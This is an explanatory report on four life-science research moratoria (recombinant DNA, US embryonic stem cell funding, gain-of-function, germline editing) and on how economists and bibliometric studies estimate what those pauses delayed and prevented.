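# What Past Research Pauses Cost and Prevented: The Evidence After the Fact

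## The four research pauses and what each one stopped

A research pause is a deliberate stop or restriction on a type of scientific work. Scientists sometimes agree to one voluntarily, and governments impose others by law or by withholding money. Four cases from the life sciences dominate the discussion: the halt to some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, the American limits on federal money for human embryonic stem cell research from 2001, the American pause in funding for certain virus experiments from 2014, and the appeals, laws and funding bans since 2015 against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos. In each case, some people expected the research to bring medical benefits and others expected harm. Scholars have since tried to find out what the restrictions delayed and what they prevented. Interest in that question has grown as governments and researchers argue about pausing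 the development of artificial intelligence (AI).

A research pause is usually called a "moratorium". In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, a comparison of twelve historical cases, Herzog and Parson (2016) define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. They argue that describing one requires knowing its scope, who adopts it, whom it binds, and the conditions under which it ends.

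People also use the word "moratorium" loosely, sometimes on purpose. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* (1997), a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, distinguished a real suspension, in which work stops while someone studies a problem, from "a ban I don't want to call a ban", which is temporary in name only. His classic example of a real suspension was the recombinant DNA halt.

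### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes the typical experiment. An enzyme cuts open a small ring of bacterial DNA, called a plasmid, and cuts a fragment from another organism's DNA. The cut ends stick together, and the joined molecule goes back into a bacterium, which copies it. The experiments caused worry because they used *E. coli*, the standard laboratory species. Strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

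Participants at a scientific conference in June 1973 voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the matter, and the academy turned to Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist. Berg had already shelved an experiment of his own, which would have put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, after colleagues objected. The result was a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974 with eleven signatures. In it Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment:

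- building new plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have;
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The signatories asked colleagues only to weigh carefully any plans to join ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA, so the pause did not cover that work. The pause had no legal force and was to last until somebody had evaluated the hazards better or found a way to keep the molecules from spreading. The signatories asked for an expert committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that they had few data and were acting on potential rather than demonstrated risk.

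Scientists seem to have complied with the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes compliance as universal, and Cook-Deegan knew of no violations. The letter did not provide for inspections, though, so both judgements rest on what researchers reported or their colleagues noticed.

The halt ended on 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Some 150 people from thirteen countries, mostly molecular biologists, had spent three and a half days there arguing over the risks. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts how the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner forced a vote on the sentence "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over", which passed overwhelmingly. Within a day, the new NIH committee adopted the conference's provisional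 statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

The voluntary halt lasted seven months, but restrictions continued. On 23 June 1976 the NIH, which Fredrickson then directed, replaced the Asilomar recommendations with guidelines it described as stricter (NIH, 1976). The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to isolated maximum-security facilities, and paired them with requirements to use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Singer listed six classes of experiment that researchers still could not do, including work with DNA from the more dangerous pathogens, the deliberate cloning of genes for potent toxins, and the release of any recombinant organism into the environment.

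These rules applied to the NIH's own laboratories and the researchers it funded. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the original version applied to nobody else, so a company spending its own money could legally ignore it. Members of Congress introduced about sixteen bills over several years, but none passed. A few local governments, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, declared their own moratoria. Fredrickson dates the first substantial loosening of the rules to the end of 1978. Estimates of the episode's cost therefore depend considerably on whether they treat the episode as ending in 1975 or in 1978.

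### Federal money for embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells (hESC) come from the inside of an embryo a few days old. They can turn into almost any type of cell in the body and can keep dividing in the laboratory for a very long time. The descendants of one embryo's cells are called a "line". Researchers hoped to grow replacement tissue for people with Parkinson's disease, diabetes or heart damage. Many religious and conservative Americans opposed the work because taking the cells out destroys the embryo.

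Two American teams announced the first isolation of human pluripotent stem cells in November 1998, with private money from the Geron Corporation. They had little choice but to use private money, because since 1996 Congress had attached a clause, the Dickey Amendment, to the health department's annual budget that forbids spending federal money on creating human embryos for research or on research that destroys them. The Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* (2013) reports that in January 1999 the department's chief lawyer concluded that a stem cell is not an embryo, so federal money could pay for studies of cells derived privately by others. The NIH's *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000) put that reading into practice after a moratorium on such work, and the agency began to take applications but never funded any.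 The NIH's *Pending Stem Cell Research and Legislation* records that a review of the pending applications, due on 25 April 2001, did not take place because the new administration of George W. Bush wanted time to consider the issue.

On 9 August 2001, Bush announced that federal money could support research on existing hESC lines, which NIH (2001) took to mean lines whose derivation had begun before 9 p.m. Eastern time that evening. The lines also had to come from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, donated with consent and without payment. Federal money could not pay for deriving or using lines from newly destroyed embryos, creating embryos for research, or cloning embryos. The policy applied only to federal funds (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2001). Private donors, companies and state governments could still pay for the excluded work, and several states set up programmes to do so.

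The limit was tighter than it first looked. The White House had spoken of more than 60 lines, and the NIH at one time listed 78, but many were unavailable or unsuitable, and federally funded researchers ended up with 21. Researchers also could not use anything bought with federal money for work on newer lines. *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002) reported a March 2002 NIH notice saying that simple bookkeeping was enough to keep the two separate. The Congressional Research Service later described groups that had to build duplicate laboratories. Cautious university lawyers may partly explain the difference.

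The limits lasted until 9 March 2009, when Barack Obama revoked them in *Executive Order 13505*. The Dickey Amendment stayed in force, so federal money still could not pay for deriving new embryonic stem cell lines.

Whether the Bush policy was a pause depends on the baseline. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2006) presented Bush as the first president to provide federal money for embryonic stem cell research, while Obama (2009), in *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Removing Barriers to Responsible Scientific Research*, spoke of lifting a ban. Both descriptions are fair. The policy was an expansion compared with past spending, since the federal government had spent nothing on hESC research before August 2001 and the NIH approved its first spending in February 2002. It was a restriction compared with the guidelines of 2000, which had no cut-off date. Under those guidelines, a scientist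 with a federal grant could have worked on any privately derived line from surplus embryos, including those made in 2003 or 2007. NIH (2001) formally withdrew the relevant sections in November 2001.

Compared with the guidelines, the policy excluded only the later lines, so it did almost no harm on its first day and more as laboratories produced better cells. By January 2013, 200 lines were eligible under the rules that replaced it. The choice of baseline matters so much here that any estimate of harm from the 2001 policy must specify one.

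### Funding for virus experiments, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research, broadly, is any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. The controversial kind makes a virus cause worse disease or spread more easily. Researchers do this to learn which changes to watch for in nature and which vaccines or drugs might help. The danger is that the altered virus could escape, or that somebody could misuse the method.

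Scientists stopped some of this work themselves before any government did. Late in 2011 the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made viruses with genes from H5N1 bird flu that passed through the air between ferrets, the animals that best stand in for people in influenza research. H5N1 has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passes between people. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted a year. When the group ended it in January 2013, it advised colleagues in countries that had not yet settled their rules, including the United States, to hold off a little longer.

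The US government's pause began on 17 October 2014, after a series of biosafety incidents at federal laboratories that year. The Department of Health and Human Services' Q&A, *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), gives these incidents as the reason for reassessing the research's risks and benefits. The government stopped new funding for projects reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It also stopped such work already under way on contract and asked scientists with grants to stop voluntarily. The NIH initially wrote to the leaders of 18 projects.

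A good deal of neighbouring work remained eligible for federal money:

- testing and describing naturally occurring strains, unless the tests themselves were likely to make a virus more dangerous;
- influenza surveillance;
- experiments on isolated viral genes that produced no infectious virus;
- computer modelling.

The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project in writing as urgently necessary for public health or national security. Because the pause worked by withholding funding, it did not bind laboratories with purely private or foreign funds. It did not cover other pathogens either.

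The pause was to end when the government had adopted a policy for deciding which such projects to fund, after advice from a federal biosecurity board and two public symposia. Officials intended the process to take 12 months, but it took 38. The NIH published its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) on 19 December 2017, after the health department had issued a framework for guiding decisions on such proposals.

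### Germline editing for pregnancy since 2015

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so a child born from them carries the change and can pass it on. It became a realistic possibility after 2012, when biologists described how to use CRISPR-Cas9, a bacterial enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a short guide strand matches the sequence. Supporters hope to spare children inherited diseases. Opponents object that the enzyme can cut in the wrong place, that people not yet born cannot consent, and that editing could be used to select children's traits.

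Some countries had acted long before. In 1997 Cook-Deegan found that the intervention was a crime under German law and that the British licensing authority could not license it. In the United States, the NIH committee that reviewed gene therapy said it would not "at present entertain" such proposals, deliberately choosing that wording over an outright ban. About thirty European states have ratified a 1997 Council of Europe convention on biomedicine that prohibits genetic changes meant to be inherited.

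The newer appeals date from March 2015, amid rumours that scientists in China had edited human embryos. In *Nature*, Edward Lanphier and colleagues called for a voluntary halt that would include laboratory studies of embryos. In *Science*, a group around Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the CRISPR method, wrote that scientists should refrain from clinical use while discussion continued, but did not ask them to stop laboratory work. Two of her co-authors, Paul Berg and David Baltimore, had signed the 1974 letter. That December, the organisers of an international summit in Washington judged that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus.

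The harder restrictions came from funders and legislators. In April 2015 NIH director Francis Collins announced that the agency would not fund any use of gene editing in human embryos. That December Congress added a clause to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must clear any clinical trial of such a treatment. The clause, which Congress has kept renewing, forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. This blocks such trials at every American clinic, whoever funds them.

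Researchers have continued to edit embryos in the laboratory that nobody intends to implant, under licence in Britain and with private money in much of the United States. None of these rules covers edits to a patient's blood cells, which children don't inherit. After gene-edited children were born in China in 2018, Eric Lander and colleagues called in *Nature* for a global moratorium of perhaps five years, and in May 2025 three organisations in the cell and gene therapy field asked for one of ten years. No international body has imposed either.

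### The four side by side

| Pause | Voluntary or imposed | Money or conduct | National or international | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975; NIH guidelines from June 1976 | Voluntary at first; the guidelines then bound NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors | Conduct; from 1975, conduct as a condition of federal money | International appeal, then US rules | No date; until better knowledge of the hazards or means of containment |
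| hESC research, August 2001 to March 2009 | Imposed by the president | Federal money | US only | None |
| H5N1 transmission studies, January 2012 to January 2013 | Voluntary | Conduct | International | 60 days; lasted a year |
| Gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS, October 2014 to December 2017 | Imposed for new funding and contracts; voluntary for existing grants | Federal money | US only | No date; until a new policy, planned for 12 months |
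| Germline editing for pregnancy, 2015 to the present | Both | Both | International appeals; national laws and funding bars | None in most places; the US budget clause lapses unless Congress renews it |

By Cook-Deegan's test, the recombinant DNA halt and the 2014 funding pause were real suspensions, because each had a condition for ending and people working to meet it. The 2014 pause did last three times as long as planned. The 2001 stem cell policy had no such condition and could hardly have had one, because Bush objected to public money encouraging the destruction of embryos, and no experiment could resolve that objection. His administration did not call the policy a moratorium either, so it was a "pause" only in the general sense of a deliberate restriction.

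Herzog and Parson draw a related distinction between moratoria that serve to assess and manage a risk and those that mark a position in a conflict of principle. The distinction affects what evidence a later investigator can look for. An infection or outbreak can in principle show up in laboratory or hospital records. For people who shared Bush's view, the harm at stake in 2001 was the destruction of embryos with taxpayer support, which accident data don't measure.

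Germline editing has faced both pauses and bans. The organisers of the 2015 summit set conditions for going ahead, including a societal consensus, but gave nobody the job of deciding when that consensus had been reached. German criminal law bans it. The American budget clause looks temporary because it expires every year. Cook-Deegan had already seen this in the 1990s clauses on embryo research. In his reading, those clauses were temporary because budgets are annual, but their drafters wanted a permanent bar on federal funding.

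## How to measure the cost of a delay and the harm it averted

Judging a research pause afterwards requires two numbers. The cost of the delay is the value people lost because the pause made a benefit arrive later. The averted harm is the damage the pause prevented. Both depend on a comparison with what would have happened if the research had continued, which nobody can observe.

No one can observe both what happened and what would have happened under a different choice. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference and usually cite Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986). *Problem of causal inference*, a section of a statistics text, gives the example of a patient called Joyce, who has the standard treatment and lives another four years. She would have died after one year with a new operation, but her doctors will never know that.

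In a randomised trial, medical researchers use the average result in one large group to estimate what would have happened to the other without the treatment. Governments do not impose research pauses at random, and there have been only a few, so investigators have to estimate what would have happened without a pause from something else, such as a similar field, another country or the field's own earlier growth.

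A common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a restricted field with the change in an unrestricted one. Suppose a restricted field goes from 100 papers a year to 150 while a similar field goes from 100 to 180. The estimated loss is 30 papers a year. This estimate is correct only if the two fields would have grown equally without the pause and the pause did not affect the comparison field. If ten of the 180 papers came from scientists who had left the restricted field because of the pause, the comparison field would otherwise have reached 170, and the true loss is 20.

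### Research that never happens, happens late or happens elsewhere

Some of the work that a pause covers never gets done. Some gets done later, often by the same people, and some goes ahead on time in another country or with another funder's money.

A result is lost for good only if nobody else would have found it. *How common is independent discovery?*, a review by the economist Matt Clancy, starts from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists. Of these, 1.2 percent said that someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on, which he takes to imply a risk of about 2.5 percent over a whole project. Records of protein structures from 1999 to 2017 give 2.9 percent. If a scientist drops an idea and the chance of somebody else publishing it stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, the chance that it is still unpublished 20 years later is 54 to 67 percent. Ideas that look important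 in advance attract more competitors. At an illustrative 10 percent a year, the chance of a 20-year gap falls to 12 percent.

These rough figures describe one scientist giving up while everyone else carries on. In a pause, all the laboratories within its scope stop together, but they remember their plans, and most can resume them. The calculation is probably a better fit for projects that nobody proposed, for instance because a young researcher chose a field with steadier funding. The main uses of recombinant DNA were so clear by 1974 that the pause was unlikely to prevent them permanently.

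Work done elsewhere may also differ from the work that stopped. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that when the First World War cut Allied scientists off from those in the Central Powers, the subjects of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, American mathematicians did far less work than expected in areas that Andrei Kolmogorov's school was developing in Moscow. Communication had largely broken down in both cases, whereas American biologists could read what their British colleagues published after 2001, so research abroad probably replaced more of the lost American work than the wartime comparison suggests.

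### The price of a delay

Suppose a line of research would produce a stream of benefits. People generally count a future dollar as worth less than a present one, and the discount rate, r, is the yearly rate at which its value falls. Adding up all the benefits after discounting gives their present value, V. If the whole stream arrives d years late and is otherwise unchanged, every benefit in it shrinks by the factor e^(−rd), so the stream is now worth V × e^(−rd). The cost of the delay is the difference:

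**cost = V(1 − e^(−rd))**

In a hypothetical case, a discovery would bring benefits of $1 billion a year forever, and the discount rate is 3 percent. The present value is $1 billion divided by 0.03, or about $33.3 billion. With a two-year delay, rd is 0.06 and 1 − e^(−0.06) is about 0.058, so the delay costs about $1.9 billion. This is two years of benefits, slightly reduced by discounting.

As d grows, the cost approaches V. Losing the discovery permanently would therefore cost $33.3 billion, about 17 times as much as the two-year delay. Even a one-in-ten chance that a pause permanently ends a line of work would add $3.3 billion to its expected cost, which is more than the cost of the delay itself. If someone else has a constant chance λ of rediscovering an abandoned idea each year, the expected loss is about V × r/(r + λ). At a 3 percent discount rate, this is a little over half of V if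 the chance of rediscovery is 2.5 percent a year, and less than a quarter if it is 10 percent.

The 3 percent rate is conventional. According to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, the US government's 2003 guidance applied 3 percent to consumption and 7 percent to investment, a 2023 revision replaced both with 2 percent, and the Trump administration then restored the 2003 rates. In the example, the choice of rate barely changes the cost of the two-year delay, which is $1.96 billion at 2 percent and $1.87 billion at 7 percent, even though V falls from $50 billion to $14.3 billion.

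The discount rate matters much more when research takes a long time to become useful. If the benefits begin 20 years after the research, the same two-year delay costs about $1.3 billion at 2 percent and less than $0.5 billion at 7 percent. Data cannot settle which rate is right. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, sees few ethical reasons to count future people for less, but he discounts anyway because each year there is some chance that past trends will stop being a guide to the future.

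V should include everything that people gain. Philipson, Sun and colleagues argue that the usual estimates of what slow drug development costs omit two large items, the seller's lost profits and the lost consumer surplus, which is the value buyers get beyond the price they pay. The second can be much larger. According to estimates published by the Manhattan Institute, releasing the combination therapy that made HIV treatable a year earlier would have raised the manufacturer's profits by $4 billion. That is about a fifth of what the extra year would have been worth to patients, so an investigator who looked only at company accounts would miss most of the loss.

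The same estimates show how the choice of cases can inflate V. The analysts picked the HIV therapy and the other drugs they studied because those drugs were great successes. Most research achieves nothing comparable, and nobody deciding on a pause knows which projects will succeed on that scale.

### Why the real cost is usually smaller

In the formula, d is the delay in the benefit, which can be much shorter than the pause. The Bush limits on stem cell funding lasted seven years and seven months, but treatments may be delayed by less than that. Displacement shortens d because other laboratories do some of the work in the meantime. For example, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) found in *Growing Stem Cells* that elite American institutions and researchers with foreign partners drove the later American work. Catch-up shortens d further if funding and staff increase sharply once the restriction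 ends. In the hypothetical case, recovering one of the two lost years cuts the cost from $1.9 billion to just under $1 billion.

A close substitute reduces V, because only the improvement over the substitute arrives late. Mitchell (2017), in *Value of time/Cost of delay in R&D*, makes this correction for companies. He estimates that delaying a product with mature sales of £10 million a year and a 50 percent gross margin costs about £100,000 a week, but says a company must allow for continued sales of the product it had planned to withdraw. In the hypothetical case, if an existing treatment provided 80 percent of the benefit, V would fall to $6.7 billion and the two-year delay would cost about $0.4 billion. With one year of catch-up as well, the cost would be about $0.2 billion, a tenth of the first estimate.

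A pause can have a chilling effect that also delays related research the rules allow. Working around a restriction adds to the cost too, as it did for the stem cell groups that built duplicate laboratories. Scientists who cannot do the paused work usually do something else of value, which offsets part of the cost. Estimates seldom subtract that value, which is very hard to measure.

### The chain behind averted harm

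To estimate averted harm, an investigator needs to know:

- the hazard without the pause, meaning how likely an accident or misuse was and how much damage it would have done;
- the share of that hazard that the pause removed;
- whether the pause prevented the harm or only postponed it.

Another hypothetical case shows how much depends on the last of these. Suppose a set of experiments has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that would cost $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a three-year pause seems to avert $300 million. If 40 percent of the hazard is in laboratories the pause does not cover, the figure falls to $180 million. If scientists then do the same experiments three years later with the same precautions, the pause has only postponed the harm, and the gain under the cost-of-delay formula is $180 million × (1 − e^(−0.09)), or about $15 million.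 If people instead use the three years to develop precautions that halve the risk, the gain is about $98 million.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of AI development, uses a distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. "Step hazard" comes from each advance, however fast or slowly people make it. "State hazard" builds up for as long as a dangerous thing exists. In Gan's account, a pause removes the step hazard for as long as the pause lasts, but the state hazard continues. In a virus laboratory, making a new strain would be a step hazard and keeping it in a freezer would be a state hazard, so a pause on making new strains would not reduce the risk from those already stored. In Gan's model, lasting protection comes from the safety knowledge that researchers build up, so a pause in which nobody learns anything about safety gains little.

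Delaying a harm can also end up preventing it, even if the people who paused do nothing more. Clancy imagines funding that speeds up science and hastens a discovery that lets individuals engineer dangerous viruses. Without the funding, society might have had defences in place before the discovery, which would have prevented attacks with those viruses. A pause can similarly give society time to build defences, though nobody can know beforehand whether those defences will arrive.

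The size of the hazard without the pause is usually the least certain number. For engineered pandemics, Clancy relies on a forecasting tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were specialists and half were "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. He calculates that the specialists' estimates were 20 times the superforecasters' for the yearly risk of death and 140 times for the yearly risk of extinction. Only 14 of the participants were biosecurity specialists, so the gap is uncertain. Later experience narrows such a range slowly, because a record without accidents only sets an upper limit on the hazard. After a pause, such a record is equally consistent with the pause having worked and with the danger never having existed.

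The share of the hazard that a pause removes depends on compliance and scope. The 2014 pause covered only federally funded work. If most of the work moved abroad, the pause had a low cost but also averted little harm, so defenders who cite the move as evidence of a low cost cannot also claim a large averted harm. Work that moves to less careful laboratories may even increase the total hazard.

A precaution can create risks of its own, which an investigator has to subtract from the harm it averted. Hansen and Tickner give an example in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency. In the late 1970s, American regulators considered banning nitrites in cured meat because nitrites can form carcinogens. They cut the permitted amount instead, since nitrites also prevent botulism.

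### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

An ex ante judgment uses only what the people deciding knew or could reasonably have found out, while an ex post judgment also uses everything people learned afterward. The two can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake.

Suppose a pause costs $1.9 billion and removes a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The expected averted harm is $5 billion, so the pause is a good decision. But there is a 95 percent chance that no disaster would have happened anyway, and if later research shows there was nothing to fear, the pause will look like a waste of $1.9 billion. If the evidence at the time had instead put the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000, the expected averted harm would have been only $100 million and the pause a poor decision. People would still praise its advocates for their foresight if the danger turned out to be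 real.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles along with their results. The students knew they had all the information available to the person deciding, but they still rated that person's thinking as better when the result was good. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people and found the bias again.

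Hansen and Tickner collected 88 regulations and scares that critics had called false alarms and found that only four met their definition of needless precaution. Under that strict definition, regulators had to have acted, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the feared risk was absent. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was unsettled. Some of the unsettled cases may be false alarms that nobody has yet shown to be false, and the two researchers accept that others might sort the list differently. The 88 cases came from critics of regulation rather than from a sample of all regulations, so the count does not measure how often precaution proves needless.

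In January 1976 a new flu strain, resembling the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials suspended the programme over a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, after about 40 million people had been vaccinated. The disease struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million others.

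Even with hindsight, Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists believed about flu at the time. But there is still reason to fault it, even using only what was known then. One member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic, and according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea. Hansen and Tickner also defend the 1977 warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, because it caused bladder cancer in rats and nobody could have known then that the mechanism was irrelevant to humans.

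Judged before the outcome is known, a temporary pause has another benefit, which is time to learn before doing something irreversible. Economists call this "quasi-option value", and *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) includes it in an estimate of what India lost by delaying a vitamin-enriched rice. The time is valuable even if people learn there was no danger, because they can then go ahead with less fear. It is less valuable if nobody does the research that would settle the question.

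### The study designs in use

Investigators of the four pauses have mostly measured one part of these calculations at a time.

| Design | What it measures | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Publication and citation counts | Lost or delayed research output compared with similar fields | Papers are not treatments; scientists who switch fields can inflate the comparison group |
| Company and clinical trial data | Number and timing of commercial projects | Firms drop projects for many reasons; the data omit firms that nobody founded |
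| Histories and participants' accounts | Delay to particular projects; compliance | Memory and self-interest; famous projects get most of the attention |
| Hazard experiments | The hazard without the pause | Tests cover few organisms and conditions |
| Grant records | Which projects stopped, changed or resumed | They omit proposals that nobody wrote, and private or foreign work |
| Accident data | How often laboratories have accidents | Under-reporting; short records rarely include the worst events |
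| Country comparisons | Displacement and breaches | Countries differ in much besides their rules |
| Economic models | Cost of delay and averted harm in money | The results depend on assumed values for V, d and the hazard |

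## Publication and citation studies of the US limits on stem cell funding

The US limit on federal funding for hESC research is the best measured of the four pauses. It applied to scientists in one country from a known date, so researchers can compare them with scientists abroad, and it lasted long enough to affect the scientific literature. Furman and colleagues estimated that American work ran 35 to 40 percent below the expected level after 2001. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant effect on the country's total output. The two main studies disagree less than these results suggest, and much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison field.

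### Tracing citations to sixteen papers

Scientists cite the work they build on. If a policy discourages a line of research, fewer new papers should cite the ones that opened it. Furman and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement as follows:

1. They took a survey of stem cell science that the NIH had written for the new administration in June 2001, which named 110 important papers. Seventeen concerned hESC, and their citation database covered 16 of those.
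2. For comparison they took 51 papers on RNA interference (RNAi), a way of switching off a chosen gene with matching RNA. The list came from Ambion, a company that sold RNAi products. American-led teams published the breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and no government restricted RNAi.
3. For each year from 1996 to 2007 they counted the new papers that cited each core paper, and sorted them into American and foreign by the address of the author who handled correspondence.
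4. They calculated how the ratio of American to foreign citations changed for the hESC papers after 2000, and compared that with the change for the RNAi papers.

This is a difference-in-differences design with an extra comparison. Comparing Americans with foreigners controls for worldwide changes in interest in stem cells, and the comparison with RNAi papers controls for the general decline in the American share of science. The model also allows for some papers always attracting more citations than others, and for citations declining as a paper ages.

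With RNAi as the comparison, the American shortfall averaged 41 percent from 2002 to 2007, with a margin of error of about 27 to 52 percent. It peaked at 60 percent in 2003 and shrank to 21 percent by 2007, a difference that could be chance. American work did not exceed the expected level in any year after 2000, so Americans returned to near the normal rate without making up what they had missed.

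Twenty-five leading American universities had an average shortfall of 33 percent and recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions averaged 46 percent and had still not fully recovered by 2007. Furman and colleagues also interviewed researchers and concluded that the limits mattered least where private money was easy to raise. Harvard, for example, opened a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million in donations by 2006. Foreign partners also helped, since papers by Americans alone fell furthest, while papers with both American and foreign authors fell significantly only in 2001.

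The estimate for 2001 is a reason for caution. It puts American work 51 percent below the expected level, almost as large a shortfall as in the next two years. Yet Furman and colleagues estimate that projects take six months to a year from start to publication, so Bush's August announcement can hardly have affected papers that appeared that year. They attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, and accept that they cannot fully separate the effect of the uncertainty from that of the policy. Even the uncertainty does not easily explain the fall in papers from early 2001, which mostly describe work done before the election was settled.

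The estimates for earlier years also drift down, from 20 percent above the expected level in 1996 to 36 percent below it in 1999 and 11 percent below in 2000. They rest on small numbers, and none is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. But if American work was already declining before Bush took office, the method counts some of that decline as an effect of his policy.

### Counting experiments instead

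Many papers that cite hESC research report no hESC research themselves. Some are reviews, and others belong to neighbouring fields. Vakili and colleagues counted only 42 hESC papers worldwide in the five years after the first isolation of hESCs in November 1998. In the citation data, American authors alone had published 442 papers citing the core hESC papers by the end of 2001, so by that count at most a tenth of them can have been hESC papers.

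So the deep early shortfall is mostly in discussion of hESC and in related research. That could still be a loss, since people who write about a field or work in a neighboring one may be preparing to enter it, but it is a different loss from experiments that never took place. Furman and colleagues mention two further weaknesses of their method. It misses entirely new lines of research that don't build on the core papers, and it would give misleading results if Americans had stopped citing hESC work to avoid their funders' attention.

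The alternative is to read the papers and count only those that used the cells. Owen-Smith and McCormick (2006), in *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research*, searched the literature up to the end of 2004 and found 1,392 papers, of which only 132 used or derived hESC. They reported a widening gap between American output and that of other countries, and warned that the United States was falling behind. They did not compare the gap with those in other fields, so they could not tell whether it was unusual.

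Aaron Levine, a policy researcher, did make such comparisons, using citations. Levine (2005), in *Trends in the Geographic Distribution of Human Embryonic Stem-Cell Research*, found that the American share of hESC publications was significantly lower than in five less contentious fields, and that it fell sharply in 2003. A larger study, Levine (2008), *Identifying Under- and Overperforming Countries in Research Related to Human Embryonic Stem Cells*, examined the 1,112 papers that had cited the first hESC paper by 2006. Americans had written 36 percent of them, compared with 47 percent of the papers citing the first RNAi paper and 46 percent of those citing a random set of 50 much-cited biology papers from 1998. Levine thought the funding limits were a likely cause, but noted that American scientists might also have moved to companies, where they have less reason to publish.

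Levine's shares also help explain why the Furman estimate sounds so large. If Americans write 36 stem cell papers for every 64 by foreigners, the ratio is 0.56. For RNAi, the ratio is 47 to 53, or 0.89. The first ratio is 37 percent lower than the second, so an 11-point gap in shares amounts to about the same shortfall as the 35 to 40 percent that Furman and colleagues estimated.

Counts limited to papers reporting experiments give a different result, with a steady American share. Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, checked nearly 6,000 search results by hand and kept 989 papers that reported experiments on hESC. American groups wrote 41 percent of them, and their share stayed near 40 percent for six years. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent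 Stem Cells*, extended the count and got 41.2 percent for 2002 to 2006 and 41.6 percent for 2007 to 2011. For 2003, the worst year in the Furman estimates, they found that Americans wrote 14 of 31 papers, or 45 percent. That is too few papers to prove much, but the share doesn't suggest a collapse.

*The race is on* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) reported that American output was slowing relative to that of foreign laboratories between 2008 and 2010, whereas some other counts of papers found a steady American share. Löser and colleagues suspected that the two groups had used different rules for including papers, but could not check because the DeRouen group's data were not public.

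Vakili and colleagues identified 1,847 hESC papers from 1999 to 2010. The American share of these papers was 34 percent, the same as the American share of RNAi papers and higher than the 31 percent American share of other stem cell research since 1980. American output lagged in the early 2000s and then kept pace. They concluded from these results that the policy had no significant aggregate effect.

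| Study | What it counted | US share of hESC work | US share of comparison field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levine (2008) | Papers to 2006 citing the first hESC paper | 36% | 47% of RNAi; 46% of much-cited biology |
| Löser and colleagues (2012) | hESC experiments, 2007 to 2011 | 42% | No restricted-versus-unrestricted test |
| Vakili and colleagues | hESC papers, 1999 to 2010 | 34% | 34% of RNAi; 29% of other stem cell work in the same years |

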